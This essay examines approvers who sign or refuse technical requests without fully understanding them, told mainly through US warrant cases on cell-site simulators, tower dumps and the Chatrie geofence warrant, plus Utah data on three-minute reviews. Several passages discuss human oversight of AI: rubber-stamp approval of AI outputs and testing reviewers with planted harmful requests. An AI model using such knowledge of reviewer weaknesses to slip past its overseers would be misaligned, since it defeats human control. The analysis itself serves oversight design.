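# When human overseers refuse, or are not competent, to approve technical decisions

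## What an approval step is meant to do, and how it fails

An approval step requires someone's consent before an action can go ahead. Police usually need a judge's permission to search a house, and medical researchers need an ethics board's permission to recruit patients. Companies that use AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves, may require a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it. The approver is the person or body whose consent is required, and the applicant is whoever asks for it, usually the party that knows the technology best. Approvers sometimes have a competence gap, meaning they cannot judge everything the rule requires them to judge.

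A 2012 hearing in southern Texas exposed such a gap for both the applicants and the judge. A US Drug Enforcement Administration agent no longer knew a suspect's phone number. To find the new one, he wanted to use a "stingray" for sixty days. This device, generally called a cell-site simulator, imitates a phone mast so that nearby phones identify themselves to it. *In re Application of the U.S. for an Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2012) records that the application, which the prosecutor had based on a standard Department of Justice form, did not explain the technology. It also left out how many places the agents would use the device in, for how long, how close to the suspect, and what would happen to the numbers it collected from bystanders' phones. The magistrate judge, a judicial officer who decides such requests, raised these points at the hearing and got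 no specific answers. Neither the agent nor the prosecutor seemed to understand the device very well, and the judge, who noted "some discomfort in trying to explain it", refused the application.

### Why anyone has to ask first

The classic reason for requiring approval is to leave the decision to someone with no stake in the result. In *Johnson v. United States* (1948), narcotics officers in Seattle had smelled burning opium in a hotel, knocked at the door it came from, arrested the woman inside, and found opium and a pipe that was still warm. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a magistrate might well have let them search because of the smell, but it overturned the conviction because they had not asked one. Justice Jackson wrote that the step from evidence to search belongs to someone neutral and not to an officer engaged in "the often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime". A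 magistrate could add this neutrality even though the officers surely knew more about opium than most magistrates did.

American law gives this neutral judgement a fixed form, and some of its terms recur in the cases on surveillance technology. A warrant is a judicial officer's written order permitting a search or an arrest. The applicant supports the request with an affidavit, a written statement made under oath. Probable cause means reasonable grounds, based on the facts in the affidavit, to believe that someone has committed a crime and that the person or place in question is connected to it. Particularity means that the warrant must describe exactly which place the police may search and whom or what they may seize. The proceeding is ex parte, meaning that the judge hears only the applicant, because a suspect who knew of the request could destroy the evidence.

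The procedure provides more than neutral judgement. It also makes the applicant set out reasons, attaches names to the decision and leaves a record, all of which can be useful even when the approver has understood little. In 1976 two detectives in Dover, Delaware, swore that they had spoken in person with two people at the youth centre where their suspect, Jerome Franks, worked, and that both had described his usual clothes. A justice of the peace issued a search warrant based on their affidavit. Franks's lawyer later said that the detectives had interviewed neither person, and offered to call both as witnesses. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) that a defendant who makes a substantial showing of deliberate or reckless falsehood in an affidavit must get a hearing. If he proves the falsehood, and the rest of the affidavit cannot support probable cause, the prosecution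 cannot use the evidence from the search. The Court did not decide whether these detectives had lied. The justice of the peace had no way of knowing, but a later court could look into it because the sworn affidavit contained names and dates.

Under *Franks*, this protection does not cover negligence or innocent mistakes. For those, the Court conceded, the magistrate remains "the sole protection of a citizen's Fourth Amendment rights". Technical errors can easily fall into this gap, because an agent who misdescribes a device he does not understand is not lying. If the judge does not catch the error when the request comes in, a *Franks* challenge will not correct it.

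Making someone responsible for an approval can also go wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a multidisciplinary framework for human oversight, warns of arrangements that make people answerable for harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A signature given under such an arrangement mainly serves the applicant, who can point to it afterwards.

### Signing, refusing and not answering

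An approver who cannot evaluate a request may simply sign it, and in the extreme case becomes a rubber stamp, approving requests whatever their merits. Employers told Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that their hiring managers reviewed the scores an automated system gave to applicants and then chose by hand whom to take forward. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent signs that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates at all, so for those candidates the score was in effect the decision. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, gives a far graver example, drawn from human-rights and press reports. Military officers approved the outputs of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, mostly to confirm one demographic characteristic, without examining or understanding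 how the system had classified the target. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which sorts the roles people play in running AI systems, classes someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, as part of the process rather than as an overseer.

A conscientious approver may read the whole application, fail to follow it and sign out of trust in the applicant. The signed document looks the same as one a careless approver signed without understanding it.

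Refusing because one does not understand is the more defensible response, at least the first time. It leaves the problem with the party best able to solve it. The Texas prosecutor, for example, could have found out how the device worked and applied again. But such refusals block good requests as well as bad ones. If the approver neither says what is missing nor looks for help, useful work stops and nobody learns anything from the refusal.

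Overseers also refuse on principle. In 2005 Magistrate Judge Smith, of the same Texas district, turned down a request to follow a phone's location through the network's records. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *In re Application for Pen Register and Trap/Trace Device*, he held that such records amount to tracking and that the government needed probable cause, which the statutes it relied on did not require. Because he objected to the legal basis of the request, the approval step worked as designed, whether or not his reading of the law was right. Real refusals often have mixed motives. The 2012 judge also had a legal objection, because the statute called for a phone number and the agents were trying to find that number. It matters which motive is the main one, because a better explanation of the technology will not resolve an objection of principle.

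Approvers can also fail to answer, whether because they are away, overloaded, or reluctant to put their name to a decision. The outcome then depends on whether silence counts as approval or refusal by default.

### Where a competence gap comes from

The law on warrants has long treated competence as a requirement separate from neutrality. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), a man arrested for impaired driving objected that a court clerk with no legal training had issued the warrant. The Court held that whoever issues a warrant must be neutral and detached, and must also be capable of determining whether probable cause exists. It found that the clerks met both requirements. They could issue arrest warrants only for breaches of city ordinances, such as drunkenness or trespass, and nobody had shown that this was too hard for them. On that reasoning, whether someone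 is capable depends on the request as well as the person. A clerk or judge who can assess an affidavit about a drunk driver may be unable to assess one about a cell-site simulator.

An approval step can fail for lack of time as well as lack of expertise. In *Shadwick*, Justice Powell observed that a judge with a crowded docket might give warrant requests brisker treatment than a clerk would. The better-qualified approver can therefore do the worse job. Many warrant hearings are also rushed because, as the Court noted in *Franks*, police want to act before evidence disappears, which does not always leave time to question the officer at length.

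The approver may also have incomplete or misleading information, which usually comes from the applicant. In an ex parte hearing, nobody is present to contradict the applicant. For AI systems, Gaube and colleagues specify that the overseer must have access to the relevant sign of trouble, notice it, and interpret it correctly. An interface that buries a warning among forty others makes it available but hard to notice.

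These causes call for different remedies, so it helps to know which one is at work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on AI in software security, proposes a separate measurement for each. For competence, Ghanem would test how many deliberately planted faults the reviewer catches without help. For time, he would compare the usual length of a review with the time available. For information, he would audit the decision records for missing fields. The Texas hearing does not fit neatly into this scheme. The judge knew enough to ask about bystanders, distance and duration, but the applicants did not have the answers, and training the judge would not have supplied them.

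Understanding is also not enough by itself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements for an effective overseer from earlier work: causal power (the ability to change the outcome), epistemic access (knowledge of what bears on it), self-control, and fitting intentions (wanting the right thing). An expert whose employer punishes delay has the knowledge but may still approve everything.

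### What an approval rate can and cannot show

From outside, a lazy approver and a careful one are hard to tell apart, and the figure nearest to hand, the share of requests approved, is a poor guide. Suppose that 1,000 requests come in, of which 20 are harmful. Reviewer A reads nothing and blocks 2% of requests at random. Reviewer B reads them, and blocks 60% of the harmful ones and, by mistake, 2% of the harmless ones. On average the results are these:

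| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped (of 20) | 0.4 | 12 |
| Harmless requests blocked (of 980) | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Requests approved | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| Share of blocked requests that were harmful | 2% | 38% |

B stops thirty times as many harmful requests as A, yet their approval rates differ by little more than one percentage point because so few requests are harmful. If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *h* the share of harmful requests a reviewer blocks and *f* the share of harmless requests they block, then the approval rate is 1 − [*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*]. With *p* at 0.02, raising *h* from 2% to 60% lowers the approval rate by 0.02 × 0.58, or 1.16 percentage points.

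Even that small difference could shrink or disappear. If applicants behaved better and only 2 requests in 1,000 were harmful, B would approve 97.9%. If B instead sent the 12 harmful requests back and signed them once the applicants had removed the harmful part, B's approval rate would be 98.0%, the same as A's. A very high rate, like that of Utah judges on warrants, could therefore come from either kind of reviewer. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) makes the same point about AI: when reviewers pass most outputs unchanged, the model may be good or the review may be a formality. A low rate doesn't prove that review is careful either, since a reviewer who blocked half of all requests by tossing a coin would look strict. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) accordingly pairs rejection and correction rates with a qualitative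 review of individual cases.

Planted cases separate the two reviewers quickly because they measure *h* directly. If the pile includes ten planted requests known to be harmful, A will miss all ten about 82% of the time, and B about once in 10,000. Kasneci and Kasneci list the detection of planted errors as an indicator of real oversight, along with review time and the rate at which reviewers override or escalate. Ghanem's cruder test is that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its output. Planted cases test only for the kinds of harm their designer thought of, so a reviewer can score well on them and still miss something new.

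Written reasons also help, provided the approver must give them for approvals as well as refusals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, together with audits of a sample of approvals. If only refusals require reasons, approving becomes easier than refusing, and auditors have no reasons to review for approved requests. Reasons can also become boilerplate, so the changes an approver required, such as a narrower search, a shorter period or a duty to delete bystanders' data, are often stronger evidence of scrutiny. Courts in particular have to rely on such evidence to assess their magistrates. A court can hardly test magistrates with planted warrant applications, as a company can test its reviewers, because an officer would have to swear to a false affidavit.

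## Judges asked to approve phone-tracking devices

The cell-site simulator in the 2012 Texas hearing works because mobile phones search for a network automatically. A phone that is switched on, even when not in use, connects to the most attractive mast within range and identifies itself with a long number, the IMSI (International Mobile Subscriber Identity). A simulator sends out a more attractive signal than the real masts, so nearby phones connect to it instead and transmit their numbers. It belongs to no network and cannot carry calls, and phones close to it may lose service while it is running. Magistrate Judge Beth Jantz compiled this description for a Chicago case, *In re Warrant Application for Use of a Canvassing Cell-Site Simulator* (2023), mostly from the government's filings.

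If the police already know a phone's identifier, they can use the simulator to find whoever is carrying it by following the direction and strength of the phone's signal. In December 2020 the government asked a magistrate judge in Washington to let it use a simulator for thirty days to find a fugitive's phone, whose number it had. The judge granted the request three days later but refused to seal it, as he recorded in *In re the Use of a Cell-Site Simulator* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia).

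Police use canvassing in cases like the Texas one, where they know the suspect but not the phone. Agents switch on the simulator near the suspect in several places and record every IMSI it receives. The suspect's IMSI should be the only one that turns up in every place. Each IMSI also shows which company the phone uses, and agents can get the subscriber's name, address and phone number from that company with a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval. A search for one phone therefore leaves agents with IMSIs that they could use to identify everyone whose phone was nearby.

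### Asking for less than a warrant

For years, federal agents often sought permission to use these devices under a statute meant for much simpler ones. A pen register originally recorded the numbers dialled from one telephone, and a trap-and-trace device recorded the numbers of incoming calls. To get an order for either, a government lawyer has to certify that the information is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation. If the certification is complete, the judge must sign the order without weighing the facts behind it. Brian Owsley, the magistrate judge who refused the 2012 Texas request, later called this standard "very low" in *TriggerFish, StingRays, and Fourth Amendment Fishing Expeditions* (2014).

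| Type of request | What the applicant provides | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pen-register order | A lawyer's certificate that the information is likely to be relevant to an investigation | Whether the certificate is complete |
| Order for a phone company's records, under section 2703(d) of the federal criminal code | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to an investigation | Whether the facts give reasonable grounds to think so |
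| Search warrant | A sworn statement of facts, with a description of the place to search and the things to seize | Whether there is probable cause, and whether the description is particular enough |

In 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act widened the legal definition of a pen register to cover any device or process that records "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information". A phone sends signalling information when it identifies itself to a mast, so prosecutors could argue that a stingray was a kind of pen register. The Texas application accordingly described the stingray as a way to detect the radio signals by which phones identify themselves to the network.

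This choice of statute affected what judges learned. Because the statute required only a certificate, neither judges nor prosecutors had much reason to find out how the devices worked.

### The Texas refusals

The best-known early resistance concerned phone companies' records rather than simulators. In 2005 Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith refused prosecutors' request for a running account of which masts a phone was using. According to a document on the website of EFF (2016), a digital-rights group, the government argued in such cases that mast data was both signalling information under the pen-register law and a customer record under the law on stored records, and so did not need probable cause. It combined the two statutes because Congress had ruled out tracking a customer's location on pen-register authority alone. Smith thought that neither law authorised tracking by itself and that combining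 them did not authorise it either. In June 2006 a district judge in northern Indiana upheld another magistrate judge's refusal of two requests for mast data.

Later refusals, many of them about searches of email accounts and computers, became known as the magistrates' revolt. The Volokh Conspiracy's *District court overturns magistrate decision* describes the revolt as an effort by "a handful of federal magistrate judges" to give privacy more protection. There are several hundred such judges. As the title indicates, the refusals did not always survive review.

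In a 2012 order for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Owsley applied similar reasoning to a simulator. He listed half a dozen rulings, including Smith's, in which courts still treated a pen register as something aimed at a particular phone after the 2001 amendment. The prosecutor had trouble with the law as well as the technology. He did not know the rulings that Owsley raised at the hearing, and offered to bring supporting cases the next day.

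Owsley's questions about places, duration, distance and bystanders required no knowledge of radio. Most were about the agents' plans rather than the device, and an agent who plans to park outside a suspect's house with a stingray should know roughly how long he will stay. Because the agent and the prosecutor could not answer these questions, Owsley could tell, without understanding the equipment well himself, that they did not understand it very well.

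He took the same approach to tower dumps, in which a phone company hands over the records of every phone that connected to a particular mast during a given period. In September 2012 he refused four requests for them in *In re U.S. ex rel. 18 U.S.C. Section 2703(D)* (2012). He again found that the applicants did not understand the technology, and that without that understanding "they cannot appreciate the constitutional implications of their requests", according to a passage reproduced by the legal website Dallas Justice. They had also not said what they would do with the data of innocent people, who probably numbered in the hundreds.

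Two requests that Owsley heard on 30 April 2013, each for records from five phone companies, show what would satisfy him. In *In re the Search of Cellular Telephone Towers* (2013), the government sought search warrants for records covering four minutes near a crime scene and supported them with an agent's affidavit, and Owsley granted them. In *In re the United States for an Order Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703(d)* (2013), it sought records covering five minutes through an order with a lower legal standard, and he refused. In *In re Application for Cell Tower Records Under 18 U.S.C. § 2703(D)* (2015), a fellow magistrate judge read the three rulings to mean, in essence, that the Fourth Amendment protects such records and that the government needs a warrant based on probable cause to get them.

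On 5 August 2026, Carlton Reeves, a federal district judge in Mississippi, held that tower-dump warrants are always unconstitutional, however an applicant words them. According to Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost* (2026), he was reviewing a magistrate judge's refusal of two sets of applications.

### Judges who did not know what they were approving

Other judges did not ask Owsley's questions because nothing they were shown gave them reason to. In 2008 a federal magistrate judge in California approved the use of a "mobile tracking device" to find an aircard, a card that connects a laptop to the mobile network. Investigators suspected its user, Daniel Rigmaiden, of a large tax-refund fraud. The application omitted the facts that the device imitated a phone mast and would also collect signals from other people's phones and aircards.

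Rigmaiden, who represented himself, worked out from the case file what device the agents had used and asked the trial court to exclude the evidence. In *United States v. Rigmaiden* (2013), Judge David Campbell refused. He held that Rigmaiden could not reasonably expect privacy in an aircard, a laptop and an apartment that he had obtained under false identities. He also found that the order was a valid warrant supported by probable cause. The application had not mentioned that the device would collect other people's signals, but Campbell treated this as a detail of how the agents would carry out the search, which a warrant need not specify. He added that the agents were using a relatively new technology and had no precedent for what an application should contain.

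The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, replied that a magistrate cannot limit a search without being told what it involves. They argued that a device that sends signals into the neighbours' homes and collects the responses from their phones searches more than the suspect, and that the judge has to know this before deciding how wide the search may be. There was also evidence of similar omissions in other cases. In a 2011 email that the ACLU later obtained, a federal prosecutor in the same Californian district told colleagues that many agents were still using such devices under pen-register applications that did not make this explicit, although the magistrate judges had already raised concerns.

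The disagreement is about which matters are details that the police can decide without the judge. In *Dalia v. United States* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court said that warrants do not generally have to specify how officers will carry them out. *Simulating More Particularity* (Jantz, 2024) quotes at length from a 2022 simulator case in which a Chicago judge addressed that argument. The judge let the police decide the simulator's settings, the number of agents and whether to hide the device, but left it to the court to decide where the government may look and what it may keep. That division seems the sounder one, and under it the neighbours' phones were a matter for the magistrate. Rigmaiden might still have lost, because Campbell's point about the false identities did not depend on what the magistrate knew.

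In Milwaukee, police with a warrant to arrest Damian Patrick for violating his parole got a state judge's order to locate his phone. They found him in a car with a gun. The order suggested that police would use data from the phone company, and it emerged only on appeal that they had used a cell-site simulator. In *United States v. Patrick* (2016), two of the three judges on the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld his conviction. They reasoned that he had no grounds to complain about how the police had learned where he was, because he was wanted and in a public place. They did not decide whether using a simulator is a search.

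Chief Judge Diane Wood dissented because she did not think that permission to get data from a phone company covered a different and more powerful device. She noted that simulators with the right software could capture emails, texts, contact lists and images, and she wanted the trial court to establish what this one had done. The majority's argument is sound as to what Patrick himself was entitled to, but it also meant that the police lost nothing by not telling the judge about the device, and that the courts learned no more about it.

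In a Baltimore case, judges disagreed about whether such an order was enough. Police there used a simulator in 2014 to find and arrest Kerron Andrews. A Maryland appeals court ruled that the police had violated his Fourth Amendment rights. The Associated Press (2018) reported that Catherine Blake, the federal judge in his civil suit, held that the order met the requirements for a warrant because it contained a finding of probable cause and authorised real-time tracking. She warned against mistaking her ruling for approval. Years after the arrest, a federal appeals court sent the case back for more facts about what the original judge had approved, including the simulator's range and the kinds of data it collected.

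### Secrecy and the 2015 policy

Some of this silence was contractual, because Harris Corporation, which made most of the simulators that American police used until around 2020, required agencies to sign non-disclosure agreements before they could have one. Some police departments and prosecutors have dropped charges rather than explain the devices in court, according to This Week in Security's *U.S. judge denied feds a month-long warrant to snoop on the phones*. Such secrecy undermines the approval step more than ignorance does, since an applicant who doesn't understand a device can ask how it works.

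Officials could have told judges more. A Justice Department manual from 2005, seven years before the Texas hearing, warned that simulators might be able to intercept the contents of communications and required agents to disable this function unless they had a wiretap order. Jantz quotes the manual in her opinion.

In September 2015 the Justice Department adopted a policy that required its agents to get a search warrant before using a simulator, except in emergencies and certain other circumstances. Agents also had to tell the judge in general terms how the technique works, that it might disrupt phone service, and what they would do with bystanders' data. The Department of Homeland Security adopted a similar policy about a month later. The two policies moved most federal requests from the top row of the table to the bottom one and gave judges more information on which to base their decisions.

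But the department's internal policy is not legally binding, and the department has not conceded that it needs judges' permission. In the Chicago case that Jantz decided, the government spent much of its brief arguing that canvassing affects no Fourth Amendment interest, and that it had applied for a warrant "out of an abundance of caution". Some courts have sided with the government, including a federal court in Missouri that decided in 2019 that canvassing needs only a pen-register order. Judges in California and New York, however, had required a warrant for locating a known phone. Owsley (2022), in *George Floyd, General Warrants, and Cell-Site Simulators*, found that other courts had simply assumed a warrant was necessary, or had relied on the government's concession that it was.

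### Conditions and arithmetic

A judge who is uneasy about a device can approve it with conditions instead of refusing. In November 2015 Iain Johnston, a magistrate judge in northern Illinois, announced in a drug case that he would approve simulators on three conditions, which the Benton Institute's *Federal Judge* presents as protection for bystanders. Agents had to avoid times and places where they would pick up an inordinate number of other people's phones, such as a sporting event or a high-school graduation. They had to destroy all data except the target's within forty-eight hours of capture and confirm to the court that they had done so. They could use the data they collected only to identify the target's phone.

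A judge can write these conditions without knowing how a simulator works, and can easily check whether the agents have sent a confirmation that they deleted the data. But the judge has only the agents' word that the confirmation is true. The conditions bound only those who applied to Johnston.

Jantz went further in requiring the government to explain itself. In July 2022 the government asked her to approve thirty days of canvassing in Chicago, and she refused the next day. On 24 August another judge in the district set out the limits under which he would allow a simulator. Two days later the government applied to Jantz again and included those limits in its application. One was that agents would use the device only within a quarter mile of the suspect's home or places where they had seen the suspect.

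She did not sign this version either, but ordered the government to file a brief on the simulator's capabilities, including the size of its coverage area and how many phone users would be within it. She also invited the local Federal Defender Program, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, to respond to a redacted copy of the application. This gave her an opposing view, which judges do not normally get in these proceedings.

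The government answered that it could not say precisely how large the area would be or how many people would be in it. The range depended on the weather, the time of day, nearby masts and the operator's settings, and nobody could aim the device at a single house or even a single block. Jantz therefore estimated the number of bystanders herself. If a simulator reaches *r* miles in every direction and *d* people live in each square mile, it covers about π*r*²*d* people. Chicago had 12,059.8 residents per square mile in the 2020 census, so a range of one mile covers over 37,000 people and a range of a quarter of a mile over 2,000. As she acknowledged, these figures are very rough. For example, they ignore commuters and visitors, and they count one location when the agents wanted to use several.

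The estimate also exposed a flaw in the quarter-mile rule, which limited where agents could switch the simulator on but not how far its signal would reach. Because the area covered grows with the square of the range, a device with a one-mile range would cover sixteen times as many people as one with a quarter-mile range.

Jantz saw a similar problem with the government's promise to investigate only phones that the simulator had picked up more than once. The government wanted to include phones picked up several times at the same location, which near the suspect's home would include the neighbours' phones as well as the suspect's. It also promised to stop collecting data and delete the rest once it had identified the right phone, but it let agents decide when they had done so. They could never rule out that the suspect had another phone.

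The judge refused the application in February 2023. She did not accept the Defender Program's position that agents need probable cause for every phone whose signal they pick up, a rule that would have prevented nearly all canvassing. A narrower warrant application could therefore have succeeded.

Jantz's 2024 article in the journal of the Federal Magistrate Judges Association draws on this experience to offer colleagues a set of options. It covers simulators, tower dumps and geofence warrants, which seek the location records of every device in a marked area. Jantz writes that judges can limit the place and time, let agents learn subscribers' names only for phones that appear at several separate scenes, or order that irrelevant records be left with officials outside the investigation. A judge can also grant approval in two stages. Agents first collect anonymous identifiers, then must return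 to show probable cause for each one they want to identify by name. By then the judge has some results to review.

Expert testimony is the only tool on her list that adds technical knowledge, and its two examples come from a civil suit and a motion to exclude evidence, both after the search. The article gives no view on whether a judge should issue a particular warrant, and its examples do not all agree. It cites both the 2022 decision that accepted limits on where agents could turn on a simulator and Jantz's own rejection of the quarter-mile rule. A judge could use the article to support signing or refusing, but would at least know which questions other judges had thought worth asking.

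### Akron, 2026

On 15 June 2026 federal agents asked a magistrate judge in Ohio to let them canvass for a suspect's phone in Akron, around the clock for up to thirty days. They named five locations: the suspect's home, the places where the suspect spent the day and the night, and two other densely populated spots the suspect often visited. Passages from the order quoted in Techdirt's *Court Shuts Down Federal Officers Who Wanted To Run A Stingray Device* (2026) closely resemble the Chicago application of 2022. The agents again promised to "take no further investigative steps" until they had gathered enough data, and again gave no date for deleting the rest. The government seems to have kept much of the old wording, although a court had rejected it three years earlier.

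The Akron judge accepted that there was probable cause to believe the suspect was using one or more unknown phones to commit crimes, but refused the warrant. This Week in Security reports that the five locations were close to a university, a hospital, shops and restaurants, and that the government had supplied neither the simulator's coverage area nor an estimate of how many people it would affect. In Chicago the government had at least explained why it could not give exact figures. Following Jantz, the Akron judge compared the request to searching a whole apartment building for thirty days when there was probable cause for only one apartment. Mealey's *Magistrate Judge Denies Warrant For Canvassing Cell-Site Simulator* (2026) quotes the order as finding that the proposal met neither the particularity requirement "nor the prohibition against overbroad warrants".

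The judge noticed that an application to search an area omitted the area's size, and did not have to settle how a simulator works to do so. It is harder to say whether most judges would notice, because those who refuse often publish their reasons, while approvals tend to stay under seal. The public does not know how many similar warrants the government has sought or obtained.

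## A magistrate who signed without a question, and 33,000 warrants in Utah

A geofence warrant can affect as many bystanders as a cell-site simulator, but the police need no equipment near the suspect because a company has already recorded people's locations. The warrant orders the company to hand over data on the phones that were inside a marked area, the geofence, around the time of a crime. Many of these warrants went to Google. About a third of its active users had switched on Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, whether or not the phone was in use. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

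One of these requests came from Chesterfield County, Virginia. On 20 May 2019 a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union there, and security footage showed him holding what looked like a phone to his face. Detective Hylton followed up two tips, but neither led to the robber. On 14 June Hylton applied to a county magistrate, David Bishop, for a geofence warrant.

*United States v. Chatrie* (2022), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, reports that Bishop earned a bachelor's degree in criminal justice from Pensacola Christian College in 2016. Virginia requires its magistrates to have only a bachelor's degree, and it bars those appointed since July 2008 from practising law. Bishop became a magistrate in June 2018, began working independently that October and completed his probation in March 2019, three months before Detective Hylton's application.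 This was apparently the first geofence warrant he had signed. According to Hylton, Bishop spent fifteen to thirty minutes on it, asked no questions, changed nothing and signed. Hylton could not see him during the review, so Bishop could have consulted someone.

### Three steps and one signature

The warrant let the police collect data in three steps, which were supposed to cover fewer people each time but reveal more about them.

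| Step | What Google had to hand over | Users whose data it supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions inside a circle of 150 metres' radius during one hour, without names | 19 |
| 2 | Positions anywhere during two hours, without names | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses, phone numbers and other account details | 3 |

Google had worked out this procedure with Justice Department lawyers in 2018, because early warrants had required it to identify everyone in an area. It then objected to any warrant that omitted the safeguards, and the police had templates for what to write. Hylton had already obtained three similar warrants.

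The warrant did not say how the detective would choose people for the second and third steps, or how many he could choose, though having three steps made it look careful. A magistrate could have noticed these gaps without knowing anything about Google's database, just as Owsley noticed the gaps in the Texas applications.

The inaccuracy of the data was harder to spot. Google estimates a phone's location as a point with a circle around it. The phone should be inside the circle about 68% of the time, which leaves roughly one chance in three that it is somewhere else. When Google answered a geofence warrant, it counted everyone whose estimated point fell inside the warrant's area, however large the circle.

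For one of the nineteen users, the circle had a radius of 387 metres, more than twice that of the geofence, and took in a restaurant, a hotel, an apartment complex and a senior living facility. This person was probably near the credit union, because a reading thirty seconds earlier had put the phone at the same point with a margin of about 84 metres. A man the defence called Mr Blue is more likely to have been included by mistake. His phone appeared inside the geofence as he seemed to be driving along a nearby road, and was outside it again twenty-seven seconds later. The defence's expert thought he might never have entered the area, but the police obtained two hours of his movements. The expert also testified that he could identify Mr Blue and two other users by following their phones home and looking up public records, so leaving out their names gave them little protection.

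### Google corrects the detective

Hylton made several mistakes in carrying out the warrant. On 19 June he reported to the county court that he had executed it and seized "Data", but he did not send it to Google until the next day. After Google supplied the first set of locations, he asked for the second- and third-step data on all nineteen users at once. He said he wanted to rule out accomplices, but conceded that nine of the users fitted the crime better than the others.

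A Google employee who specialised in legal requests then phoned Detective Hylton and explained that the warrant required him to take the steps in order and to narrow the list. On 9 July Hylton asked for further data on the nine accounts, and over the next two days he asked for the identities of three of the account holders. One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whom federal prosecutors later charged with the robbery. On 12 July Hylton asked for more information linked to one of the accounts. The warrant did not allow a fourth step, and Google refused.

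Nobody went back to Bishop. A private company provided the technical check on the search, through an employee who understood the data and the procedure better than the detective did. As a result, the police did not get data on the wider movements of ten of the nineteen people.

But Google's check was not very strict. The company had no fixed limits on the size of a geofence, the period it covered or the number of people in it, and no firm rule on how far the police had to narrow a list. The specialist does not seem to have told Hylton how many names to drop, and Hylton does not seem to have told Google why he chose those nine people or those three. In practice Google required a shorter list but not a reason for including anyone on it. It was also free to change its policy, since the warrant itself did not authorize it to refuse data when a list was too long.

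A geofence warrant that a federal court in Washington, D.C., considered in December 2021 had a judge decide whose identity Google had to reveal. It used the kind of two-stage approval that Jantz later listed among her colleagues' options. The anonymous data in the first stage covered only positions inside the area, for a few minutes at a time. Investigators would pick out likely suspects from how the phones had moved, then ask the court to approve identifying them. This requires a second application, and a magistrate who asks no questions about the first may ask none about the second. But the second is easier to judge, because it concerns particular phones and the investigators have to give reasons for choosing them.

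### What the courts decided

In March 2022 Judge Hannah Lauck of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia held that Bishop's warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. The police had some reason to think that Google's data would include the robber, but no reason to suspect everyone else near the credit union. She held that the later steps did not fix this, because they let the detective and Google decide whose privacy to invade further, a decision that belonged to the magistrate. The government had argued that it had probable cause to obtain all the data on all nineteen people, including their names, without any narrowing. Lauck thought a geofence warrant might be lawful if the police had to return to a court between steps.

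She had far more help than Bishop. Google filed a brief and sent two employees to testify, each side brought its own expert, and she ruled more than two years after Chatrie moved to exclude the evidence. Even then, no expert could tell her exactly which screens Chatrie had seen when he turned on Location History. She doubted whether "any person just three years out of college" should have to rule on such a complex warrant. She also doubted that most magistrates, "with or without a law degree", understood how far these warrants reached.

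Chatrie still lost because of the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use evidence from an invalid warrant if the police reasonably relied on it. Hylton had consulted prosecutors before seeking his earlier warrants, magistrates had approved all three, and no court had yet ruled on the technique. The exception does not apply if the magistrate "wholly abandoned" the judicial role, and Chatrie argued that Bishop had done so. Lauck found no evidence that Bishop had failed to read the affidavit or had sided with the police. She also rejected a challenge to his qualifications and said officers cannot be expected to study a magistrate's CV before asking for a warrant.

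Under this reasoning, an uninformed approval can also help to excuse later warrants. The signatures on Hylton's first three warrants helped to excuse the fourth, although the magistrates who signed them may have understood them no better than Bishop understood his. Lauck warned that the exception might not save such warrants in future.

A divided panel of the federal appeals court upheld the result for a different reason, holding that there had been no search because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of location data to Google. The full court then split evenly on that question and affirmed Lauck's decision in a single sentence. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the police had conducted a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in records of where their phones have been, even over a short period. It left the appeals court to decide whether each step of the warrant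 Bishop had signed seven years earlier had probable cause and was particular enough.

By then Google had stopped holding the data. Since July 2025 it has stored Location History on users' own devices, and it told the Court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Police can still seek location records from other companies, but those companies might not check the requests as Google did.

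### Three minutes in Utah

Bishop spent longer than is typical in Utah, where half of all warrant reviews last about three minutes or less. This figure comes from *Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), the largest quantitative study of warrants so far. Utah police apply through an electronic system that alerts the judge on duty and records, to the second, when the judge opens the application and decides on it. The researchers know of no other state that records the opening time, which is needed to separate reading time from waiting time. They obtained these records for 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers submitted to about 120 judges and magistrates between March 2017 and January 2020. They also had the text of most of the approved applications.

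Leaving aside applications that officers withdrew, judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. An approval rate does not show whether anyone read the applications, so the times are the more useful evidence:

| Decision | Fastest tenth took at most | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 57 seconds | 2 minutes 50 seconds |
| Refused | 2 minutes 33 seconds | 6 minutes 54 seconds |
| All, including withdrawn | 57 seconds | 3 minutes 3 seconds |

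In Utah, refusals typically took more than twice as long as approvals, even though a refusal could in principle be quicker, since one missing element is enough to justify it. The researchers infer that judges open an application expecting to sign it and finish quickly if everything looks normal.

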